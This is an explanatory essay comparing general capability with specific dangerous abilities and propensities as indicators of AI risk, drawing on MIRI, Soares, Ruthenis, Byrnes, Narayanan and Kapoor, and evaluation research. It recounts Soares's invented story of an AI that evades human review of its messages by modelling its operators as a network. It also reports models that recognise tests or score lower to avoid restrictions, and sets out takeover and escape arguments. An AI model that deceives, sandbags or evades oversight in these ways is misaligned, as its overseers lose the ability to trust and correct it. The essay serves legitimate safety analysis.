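# Whether general reasoning ability or specific dangerous behaviours best indicate risk from advanced AI

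## The question and the distinctions it needs

People who assess risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can measure how capable a system is overall, or they can look for particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and particular acts, such as deceiving the people who run it. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-behaved yet and also as the one that probably carried the greatest risk from misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what people intend. That description seems almost contradictory if bad behaviour is taken as the sign of danger, but unsurprising if ability is.

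### How a model comes by its abilities and habits

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns to do so from examples rather than hand-written rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, usually by predicting the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, when its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resulting "base model" has learned a great deal about language and the world. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it on examples of the answers they want, rewarding outputs they like and penalising outputs they don't. Many recent models also learn to write out their reasoning, called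 the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

A model's abilities and habits come from the same training process, and developers learn about many of them only afterwards. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, defines unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards.

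Developers use evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do or of what it actually does. They may use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised extra safeguards. They may also cite the results in a published risk report, in which they argue how much danger their models pose and why.

A model that only answers questions can do harm only through the people who read its answers. An agent is an AI system that can also use tools and take actions, such as creating files, browsing the web or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent can therefore do harm directly, for example by deleting a database by mistake.

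### Skill, honesty and keys

A skilled locksmith illustrates four basic terms. She understands mechanisms and can work out a lock she has never seen before. This is her general capability, which for an AI system means how well it does across many kinds of reasoning task, including kinds nobody specifically trained it for. She can also open a bank's safe without the combination, which is a dangerous capability, meaning a particular ability that could enable severe harm. For AI systems, these include finding software flaws and helping to make a biological weapon. Her honesty is a matter of propensity, which is how often a system tends to do something when it is able to and has the chance. The keys and alarm codes her clients have given her are her access, which for an AI system covers the tools, permissions and resources that people have given it.

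The proviso in the definition of propensity matters because a model too weak to deceive anyone has shown little about whether a stronger version would. Evaluators have to separate inability from inclination in more ordinary cases too. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* assessed honesty by looking for outputs that contradicted what the model had learned, so wrong answers from ignorance did not count as dishonest.

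The line between general and dangerous capabilities is hard to draw. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine kinds of dangerous capability. They deliberately left out "generically useful" skills such as understanding text but included long-horizon planning, which is also a very general skill. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists planning and the ability to learn new tasks alongside offensive hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, uses "enabling capability" for whatever makes a risk scenario possible, and gives scientific reasoning, coding and planning as examples. Some of the disagreement about what to watch is probably about whether planning counts as a general or a dangerous capability.

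The European code covers access under the term "affordances". Bengio and colleagues divide it into access in the narrow sense (internet connections, cloud computing) and permissions (authority to run code or move money). They also consider how critical the surrounding systems are, since a failure in an energy grid does more harm than one in a spreadsheet. Access depends on how a model is deployed, so two companies can run the same model and face quite different risks if one gives it more access.

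Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) starts from the observation that a model causes harm on its own only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Propensity mainly affects whether the model makes the attempt, while capability and access mainly affect whether the attempt succeeds and how much damage follows. If the locksmith becomes half as likely to steal from any given house, but her growing reputation brings her the keys to three times as many houses, the expected number of thefts rises by half. A better-behaved model could likewise carry more risk, though this arithmetic doesn't show that any actual model does.

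Misuse differs in that a person supplies the intent. That person might ask the AI for help openly or lie to it about the purpose, and the relevant propensity is how readily the AI complies.

### Measuring what a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability and propensity also need different kinds of test. A capability test can instruct the model to perform a task as well as it can, but a propensity test has to let the model choose what to do, because otherwise it measures whether the model follows instructions.

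The difference shows up in the mathematics. Test designers often use item response theory, which treats each question as having a difficulty and each test-taker as having an ability, and estimates one from the other. In its standard form the chance of success on a question is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that propensities do not work like this. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent takes the long shot and a timid one takes the sure thing, so both do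 badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is likely inside the band and becomes less likely further outside it in either direction. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

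They then used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme of four tendencies, with questions easy enough that ability would not affect the results. A propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that the two are distinct and worth measuring separately. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the tendencies were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge.

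*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, including need for power and Machiavellianism. One AI model wrote the questions, each with an intended band, and another model judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The measurements are still fairly rough. On a seven-level scale, the two models' bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

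### Causes and indicators

A cause of danger helps produce it, so removing the cause reduces the danger. An indicator is something we can measure to estimate a risk, whether or not it causes the risk. People constantly confuse the two, and much of the argument about AI risk goes wrong as a result.

An insurer might want to know which locksmiths are likely to burgle their clients. Skill is a cause, since nobody can pick a lock without it, but it is nearly useless as an indicator because every competent locksmith has it. If the dishonest ones tend to photograph their clients' alarm boxes, the insurer would do well to ask about the photographs, even though they might cause hardly any burglaries. Banning photography would not help much, because the dishonest locksmiths could still burgle their clients and the insurer would lose a useful sign.

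Similarly, training that removes a bad behaviour from an AI model's test results may have removed its cause or only hidden it. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers who find something alarming in an evaluation to fix the underlying issue rather than make superficial changes to how the model scores.

A good indicator has to pass three tests:

- It is present when the danger is. Otherwise the people relying on it will miss dangerous cases.
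- It is absent when the danger is not. Otherwise it raises false alarms, and people learn to ignore it.
- It appears early enough to act on.

Dangerous burglars have the skill to break in, but so do some harmless people. A burglary conviction rarely gives a false alarm, but it comes too late to protect the first victim. Photographing alarm boxes might give warning early enough, but a careful thief would avoid being seen doing it. An indicator can also be good for one risk and poor for another. A model's score on questions about handling viruses is evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon, but hardly any evidence of whether it would resist its operators.

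When dangerous models are rare, most of the models an indicator flags can be safe, even if the indicator is fairly accurate. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an indicator flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. The indicator is still informative, since a flag raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 8%, and only one of the 892 unflagged models is dangerous. Whether a flag justifies holding back a release depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and for extreme harms, missing a dangerous model is far worse than holding back a safe one.

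A warning behaviour is an observed act that people take as a sign of danger, such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats abilities and behaviours that undermine human control as early warnings of losing it. This claim about indicators can be true even if the acts have done no harm so far, but it may be false if the most dangerous systems show no such acts.

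### Instrumental convergence and evaluation awareness

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful. An agent that schedules meetings and an agent that proves theorems have very different final goals, but both will get more done if they stay in operation and have more computing power. If the claim is right, a system could resist shutdown or gather resources without anyone having given it a malicious goal. Because the claim is only about what would be useful to a system pursuing a goal, whether a trained model will actually pursue such aims is an empirical question. Anthropic is concerned that rewarding long-horizon planning could, in theory, generalise into power-seeking even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. It therefore screened the training tasks for Mythos Preview, checking whether each encouraged goals reaching far into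 the real world and whether gaining power or resources would help a model score well. No task scored highly on those criteria.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it. But the more often a model can tell that it is being tested, the less reliably its good behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Capability scores can also be affected. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their use.

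### The two views

One view holds that advanced AI is dangerous because it is generally intelligent, since a system that reasons well enough across enough subjects can find its own ways to cause harm. On this view, deception, blackmail and escape attempts are symptoms of that general ability, and a capable system that shows none of them may be no safer than one that shows them.

The opposing view holds that general intelligence is too broad to indicate risk, because harm comes from particular abilities and tendencies that people can name and test. On this view, evaluators should measure those directly and treat warning behaviours as evidence of danger in their own right.

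## The view that general intelligence is the source of the danger

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argued that deception might be only a symptom of general ability. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they could simply train models not to deceive. If deceiving its operators would help a system reach its objectives, he wrote, that is a fact about the world, like the existence of a short cut, and a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one too. In his view, training therefore cannot remove deceptiveness by finding and removing certain thoughts, because deceptiveness is not a property of those thoughts.

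### How harmless habits combine into deception

Soares illustrates the point with an invented story, which he calls fanciful and does not offer as a forecast. An AI is helping to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell by planning experiments and sending instructions to a human-run biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, and this training has given it internal mechanisms that detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut it down.

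Sending experiments in batches is efficient, so the AI assembles an unusually long set of instructions. Before sending them, it checks for flaws using a technique that training has recently rewarded, which is to reduce the plan to a simple description and criticise that. The simple description is that the AI will send a lab a very long message. In the AI's records, long messages have led to delays, and the delays grow faster than the messages do. The AI extrapolates from this and estimates a more than 1% chance that its message will lock up the lab for 200 years.

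The delays occur because people read long messages before acting on them, and often reject them. The AI has no record of the rejections because its developers kept them out of its memory, so that it would not learn to resist interruption. It cannot work out the reason either, because its internal mechanisms block it from thinking about how people review its messages, which is a first step towards deceiving them. The AI therefore sees only an unexplained delay that might cause a serious accident, and its developers have trained it to avoid serious accidents.

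So it tries to reduce the delay, first by shortening the message, which fails. It then looks for patterns in past delays and finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer than familiar ones, and that delays vary with the kind of questions the operators asked that day. The obvious next step is to think about the operators, but the mechanisms block that thought. Another part of the system, which restarts stalled work, detects only that a promising line of inquiry has stopped, so it restarts the inquiry, which stalls again.

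The system then tries another general technique, translating a hard problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It turns the situation into a network of points and weighted connections with a goal to reach, a format it has used for strategy games and routing traffic between computers. Some points stand for operators, and some weights for how carefully each operator checks messages. A search of the network produces a plan to wait for a particular weekday, send a dozen or so small requests, and then send the long one. That plan would get the message past review. The mechanisms do not react, because they have never had to recognise deception represented as a network.

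Finally, the AI translates the plan back into ordinary terms and finds nothing in it that it didn't already know. Its earlier stalling now looks like a malfunction, and it begins to investigate why it can't complete certain thoughts.

Simplifying a plan, looking for patterns, restarting stalled work and translating a problem are useful habits, and none is deceptive. Soares argues that developers can teach a model to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without much loss, but that teaching it not to look at problems from new angles would cripple it. Even extending the deception detectors to abstract networks might make it worse at strategy games. Developers also can't count on catching the habit while it is weak, because it can improve gradually over many problems unrelated to deception, then lead to deception the first time the model meets a problem where deception helps.

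Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, wondered why something as exotic as a network search would be the easiest way for the AI to get around its blocked thoughts. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. Xu also thought that most people who want honest AI plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, which is more ambitious than penalising deception. Soares answered that shallow training for honest reports would fail in a similar way, because it is hard to make a system care about reporting what it knows.

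The story shows how an AI could evade its overseers without any sinister purpose, since its AI is only trying to keep a laboratory running. Because the story is invented, it can't show how likely any of this is. The harm in it is also small, just a message that nobody checked, and the argument needs further premises to get from there to a catastrophe.

### What good behaviour in weak systems is worth

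Soares argues that weak systems may be easy to make honest because they can deceive only in the obvious ways that training has taught them to avoid. Testing them would then provide little evidence about the honesty of stronger systems, which can reach the same results by more abstract routes. He compares this to people who would never stab a row of civilians but might drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands.

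Someone who accepts Soares's corollary can still learn something from a weak system's bad behaviour, even if its good behaviour reveals little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the designs that will stay safe behave well while they are weak, and that 90% of the designs that will turn dangerous also behave well while weak. If safety and danger are equally likely at the start, seeing good behaviour lowers the chance of danger only from 50% to about 49%, while seeing bad behaviour raises it to about 67%.

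Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI for which deceiving its operators really would not serve any of its goals, however thoroughly it considered the question. Or they could build one that never combines its habits of thought in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. He thinks most optimists are attempting the second, and that it would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's workings than they expect. Developers would probably have to approve the subjects the AI may think about, have it flag every new combination of ideas that sharply raises its expected success, and employ a large staff to review the flags.

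Soares describes the other route as a matter of how the AI is built. Oversight that reliably caught deception would also make deception a losing strategy, but only while the overseers could keep up with the AI.

### The argument as a whole

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets this concern within a larger argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Together with Soares's essay, it gives the following premises:

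1. "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities", so AI will go on to exceed people.
2. Such a system is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior".
3. It is also "very likely to pursue the *wrong* goals".
4. For a system with the wrong goals, deceiving people and escaping their control would be useful. This is a fact about the world.
5. A general problem-solver finds and uses such facts.
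6. Developers cannot train this tendency away without damaging the general reasoning that makes the system valuable.

If all six hold, a sufficiently capable system is dangerous even if its weaker predecessors behaved perfectly. MIRI's researchers conclude that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

To support the claim about human-level ability, MIRI points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. There are physical reasons too. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power may only require connecting ten times as many chips.

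The claim about goals needs more support, because an intelligent system need not pursue anything. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, bases the claim on the work people will want AI to do. Nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, for example, so people can only describe the result they want. The AI will meet varied and unfamiliar obstacles, so it cannot have memorised a response to each. It must work out new strategies as it goes and keep those that lead towards the result. A system that can do this reliably will act, at least approximately, as if it were pursuing outcomes.

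The report also gives a definition of a goal of this kind. If $A$ stands for the system's early actions, $S$ for the later state of the world and $G$ for success, then

$$P(G \mid S, A) = P(G \mid S)$$

A goal fits the definition if, once we know how the world turned out, knowing what the system did tells us nothing more about whether it succeeded. Curing cancer fits, but a rule such as "always act kindly" does not, because whether someone has kept it depends on what they did. The worry is that goals that fit the definition don't rule out any method of achieving them.

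The report argues that the goals would be wrong because developers train AI by rewarding its outward behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. *The problem* (2025), a version of MIRI's document for the online forum LessWrong, adds that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Much of the trouble comes from how a superintelligence would pursue its goals. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligence with almost any goal would prefer plans that are quick and reliable and that leave few important decisions to others.

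### Whether anyone would notice

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that a system's outward behaviour would not reveal when it had become generally intelligent. Ruthenis believes that general intelligence is all or nothing, and compares it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation that any other computer can. A machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness is fundamentally more limited. In Ruthenis's view, human thinking has an equivalent property, since people with enough time and paper can model any system.

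A system could acquire the machinery of general intelligence well before making much use of it, just as humans had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before they built civilisations. In a newly general AI, this machinery might have little computing power, and older habits might override it most of the time. Nearly everything evaluators observed would come from those habits, and so would nearly everything developers learned about making the system safe. Those lessons would fail once the general machinery took over. Ruthenis adds that developers already train models with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need, so the transition might take only a few steps of a single training run.

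Testing for the threshold is hard because a system can look creative without being general. If a user defines a nonsense word as −1 and asks for its sum with 3, a language model answers 2. It has learned something new, but perhaps only by filling a blank in a pattern it already had. Similarly, a model that plays an unfamiliar board game well may be blending strategies from games it knows. Inventing a new field of science would be conclusive, but Ruthenis thinks only a system already beyond human control could do it. In 2023 Ruthenis could still cite an informal sign that language models fell short, because their ideas felt "stale". AI systems have since made original discoveries in mathematics, so that sign no longer helps.

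Researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it for later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the model might succeed by combining known facts that no single person happened to know all of. If they came much later, most people would fail as well. A gap somewhere in between might make a usable test.

If Ruthenis is right, general intelligence would cause the danger but be very hard to detect from the outside. Neither general test scores nor warning behaviours would show that a model had developed it, and only tools for reading the model's internal workings could. Measuring general capability would therefore be a poor way to track the risk.

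The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that there is a sharp threshold. One commenter on the essay noted that the bar for Turing-completeness is extremely low, and asked what would follow if AI had passed the equivalent bar long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s. Researchers would then have been studying general systems ever since, and could keep learning from their mistakes. Ruthenis replied that if general intelligence did not exist, we would expect to meet animals whose thinking we could not understand at all, and we don't. That is some evidence that humans are unusually general, but weak evidence for a sudden jump. A child's reading, for example, improves gradually both before and after she becomes able to sound out words she has never seen.

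### Intelligence as a single quantity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence running from animals through people to superintelligent machines. They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable in one dimension. The commenter who questioned Ruthenis's threshold made the same point from history, noting that people once assumed logic, strategic games, language and art each required a core of general intelligence, and that engineers built systems that could do each without one.

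The argument for danger can hold even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. MIRI itself expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". Soares's account requires only that a system have a few techniques that work on many kinds of problem, and such a system could still be bad at poetry. But the argument does require that skill at getting round the obstacles in an engineering problem also work on obstacles that people have put there deliberately. Evidence that models' scores on different tests rise together would not establish this by itself, because most of those tests include no overseer to get round.

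The objection is stronger against the idea that AI will far surpass people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think games give misleading intuitions, because machines win at chess largely through speed, which matters less in most real tasks. Much of the error in election forecasts comes from chance, and they believe skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. MIRI's example of Go is weak evidence about how AI would perform at such tasks.

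### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that we should worry about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor split the loss of control over AI into two steps, in which greater capability first gives AI systems power and that power then leads to a loss of control. They would focus on keeping AI systems from gaining power, while people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on stopping capable systems from doing so and focus on giving them the right goals.

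They propose fairly ordinary methods, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They say that controlling AI without giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

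Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar position by asking what would have to fail before AI could cause a catastrophe. They write a system's effective power as

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ stands for its cognitive capabilities, $a$ for its autonomy, $r$ for its resources, $d$ for the authority people have delegated to it, $k$ for its coordination with other systems and organisations, and $\eta$ for the surrounding institutions and controls. They do not specify the function $F$, so this is a checklist and nobody can calculate anything with it. Its value is in showing how much a capability score leaves out. A fairly limited system with a critical job, or one that thousands of organisations use, may have more serious effects than a brilliant one that only answers questions.

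A defender of the intelligence view can reply that capability helps a system acquire everything else on the list. The system might find flaws in the software that confines it, or persuade someone to let it out. People also give more access to systems that do good work. Sienicki and Sienicki make part of this argument themselves. They say that an organisation that relies on an AI for something essential may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch it off, but still have no workable alternative to using it. They also warn that the limits in force at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence of the limits that will hold later.

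The two sides disagree most sharply about how a system earns access to important jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it got a more important job. This is a good answer to the worry that systems will misbehave by taking instructions too literally. But this process would not screen out a system that behaved well in minor jobs in order to get major ones, and Soares's argument leads us to expect such systems.

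Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility and call it "a mere engineering problem", albeit an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, AI can help detect deception, and safeguards elsewhere can limit the damage when detection fails. This is all plausible, but their optimism then depends on detection keeping pace with deception, which no general argument about technology can guarantee.

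The objection succeeds against the claim that intelligence alone is enough for catastrophe. Capability remains important, because restrictions that hold a weak system may not hold a strong one. The objection also gives evaluators a reason to record what access a model has, since testing the model alone will not reveal this.

### Models that learn by imitating people

Another objection concerns goals. Older arguments about AI risk relied on orthogonality, the claim that a system's intelligence and the goodness of its goals can vary independently. That claim alone is only a reason for caution. The stronger version treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by the law professor Peter Salib, points out that language models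 don't fit this picture well. They learn from human writing, so their goals should resemble human goals, and in conversation they mostly seem to.

The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one version, an AI has the goal of making exactly a million paperclips. Because it can never be completely certain of its count, it converts the solar system into equipment for checking. Today's models reason very well and show no sign of behaving like this. The essay also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that talk of catastrophe as the default was greatly overstated.

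The essay cautions that even if imitation made models human-like, further training could make them less so. Post-training now often rewards chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, which resembles the way AlphaZero learned to play board games with strategies that people found strange. Models that stayed human-like could still be dangerous, since competition over scarce resources regularly leads humans into crime and war.

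The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has given the best reply to the imitation objection. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI choosing its actions at random would never found a successful company, so if an AI does found one, something must explain how it found the right actions. In practice, he thinks, it must either copy what skilled people do or search for actions that bring about the results it is aiming at. Byrnes grants that copying humans does not make a system ruthless, but he thinks searching for results does so by default, because the search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

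He then argues that the outcome is the same whether or not language models continue to rely on imitation. If they do, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If developers instead take language models far beyond human knowledge, they will have done it by making them search for results.

To show why imitating humans would eventually stop being enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry with no outside teacher. To do the same, the models would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he believes that only the ideas' success in producing results could guide that choice for long. What the models had learned from human writing would matter less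 over time.

A commenter on the essay raised a good objection. Humans also pursue results, and they made all those inventions without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts too. A model that imitated people well enough might copy the instincts along with the inventiveness. Byrnes replied that models are much better at imitating what a person knows at a given moment than how a person goes on learning. Even so, his two explanations tend to obscure a middle case, in which a system searches hard for results but keeps much of the character it picked up from human writing.

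His argument also depends on the disputed claim that current models get nearly all their ability from imitation and hardly any from later training. He cites several papers in support, but the commenter replied that later training now makes up a growing proportion of the training developers do. The original mathematics that models have produced makes his position harder to maintain. Either imitation can produce more than he thought, or the models already do somewhat more than imitate. In that second case, their behaviour is relevant evidence after all.

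Byrnes says that the good behaviour of today's language models is "no evidence either way" about the systems he fears. If he is right, then bad behaviour by today's models, such as attempting blackmail, is not evidence about those systems either.

### Understanding without agency

People could perhaps have the benefits of intelligence without building an AI that acts. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate the uncertainty in their outputs. The system would be designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio and colleagues also suggested using it as a guardrail, to estimate whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

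Ruthenis had rejected designs like this two years earlier, arguing that creativity, general intelligence and the pursuit of goals are the same thing. Even specialising in mathematics would not avoid the danger, because its fields differ so much that a system able to invent a new one must be able to master unfamiliar ideas of any kind, and could therefore also invent deception. A system without this ability would be safe but, according to Ruthenis, not much use. The 2024 report on misalignment and catastrophe supports part of this argument, claiming that hard scientific work requires a system to keep finding new ways to reach a result.

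This reply conflates two kinds of aim. Ruthenis says that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome. That may well be true, but the outcome can simply be a correct answer. By the report's definition, a goal is worrying when success depends only on the later state of the world. Whether an answer about which protein causes a disease is correct depends on how the disease works, not on what happens after somebody reads it. A system aiming at correct answers in this sense has no reason to make the world turn out one way or another.

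Keeping such a system separate from action is much harder. Research involves choosing experiments as well as interpreting them, and each choice has effects. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that autonomy is a property of the whole deployment, since the surrounding software can give a model tools, memory and the chance to continue working unsupervised. A company could take a system that only answers questions, repeatedly ask it what to do next and carry out each answer automatically. It would then have an agent, and might well get results faster than competitors that didn't do this. Bengio and colleagues' proposal seriously challenges the claim that intelligence necessarily brings dangerous goals, but the system's safety would depend partly on people's willingness not to turn it into an agent.

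### What the view predicts

A theory that discounts good behaviour in advance risks becoming impossible to test. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the interviewer was surprised that Anthropic's coding agent had become so capable while still behaving well, and asked how much this should change his estimate of the danger. If the answer is always "not at all", the view's supporters need to name other observations that would count against it, and several such observations follow from their premises.

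Soares's account implies that training against deception will not carry over when the same opportunity appears in an unfamiliar form. Researchers could test this by training models to refuse to evade a reviewer when the task describes the reviewer plainly, then presenting an equivalent problem as a network or a strategy game, making clear to the models that it is connected to real people. If Soares is right, more capable models should find the evasive solution more often and be more likely to act on it. If they became better at recognising the problem in its new form and declined to exploit it, that would be evidence against him. His account also implies that models should become noticeably worse at solving other problems if training really stops them from finding such solutions. A method that removed the evasions and left general reasoning intact would refute his central claim.

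If Byrnes's argument is right, models that learned mainly through rewards for results should behave more ruthlessly than models of similar ability that learned mainly by imitation. Developers often build both kinds from the same base model, so researchers could compare them, although matching their abilities would take some care. Measured rates of misbehaviour would be more direct evidence about this prediction than about what superintelligence would eventually do.

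Ruthenis and the 2024 report both imply that systems without goals will fall behind at original science. If a system like Scientist AI produced important new theories without any loop of planning and action around it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that understanding and agency are inseparable. Ruthenis's claim that outward tests will miss the arrival of general intelligence is harder to check. Researchers would have to identify the relevant machinery inside a model, and nobody has said precisely what that machinery would look like.

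Narayanan and Kapoor have also made testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters particularly because restrictions on access are of little use if a system can talk its overseers into lifting them. Existing experiments do not test this kind of persuasion well. In one set of trials they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to decide whether to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. A better test would ask participants to break a rule they had good reason to keep, such as one against sharing a password.

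## The view that particular abilities and behaviours are what to watch

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, urged people who discuss catastrophic risk from AI to talk about capabilities instead of intelligence. She argued that people mean different things by intelligence, and that many associate it with consciousness or real understanding, which an AI does not need to be dangerous. Others dismiss the risk because nobody can agree on a definition. Capabilities such as long-term planning, scientific research and manipulation are easier to discuss, since researchers can test for them without first defining intelligence.

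Krakovna thought the world was on track to build generally capable AI within a few decades, and that such systems would probably outcompete or overpower people.

One reader asked why, given Krakovna's wording, anyone would build an AI that is highly capable of deception, and answered that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable of everything. Another reader compared this to chess, where a program that learns to win may learn to feint as part of playing well. Krakovna expected the capabilities on her list to grow together as models got larger, although a system could have one without the others. Claude Opus 5 offers some recent support for this, since Anthropic did not specifically train the model for hacking and thinks that whatever hacking skill it has probably came from general improvement.

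The reply is a good one against anyone who hopes that developers can simply leave dangerous abilities out, but it does not count against measuring them. If these abilities can arise without anyone planning them, developers have more reason to test for them.

### Testing for abilities and for their use

Shevlane and colleagues turned this idea into a method the same year. The group of 21, which included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, started from the harm they wanted to prevent. They called a harm extreme if it meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They then listed abilities that a model might need to cause such a harm or help someone else cause it:

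- hacking
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- building AI systems
- self-proliferation, which means escaping, earning money and running copies of itself
- situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and whether it is in a test

Most of these would be useful in an attack. Situational awareness is there mainly because it would help a misaligned model to evade oversight.

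Evaluators then test for each ability. Google DeepMind, for example, was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to get a person to say a particular word without the person knowing that this is the aim. Winning takes some skill at manipulation, but it isn't evidence that the model tends to manipulate people, because the rules require it to do so.

Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted separate tests of how a model uses its abilities. Evaluators would check whether the model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against people. They would also check whether it refuses to help malicious users.

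Under a rule of thumb that connects the two kinds of test, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Before releasing it, they would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. The developer of a capable model therefore has to show that it is safe, even if it seems well behaved. A model without those abilities might behave badly and still pose no extreme risk.

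### How companies adopted the method

Companies soon built their safety policies around such lists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover self-replication, persuasion, or models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

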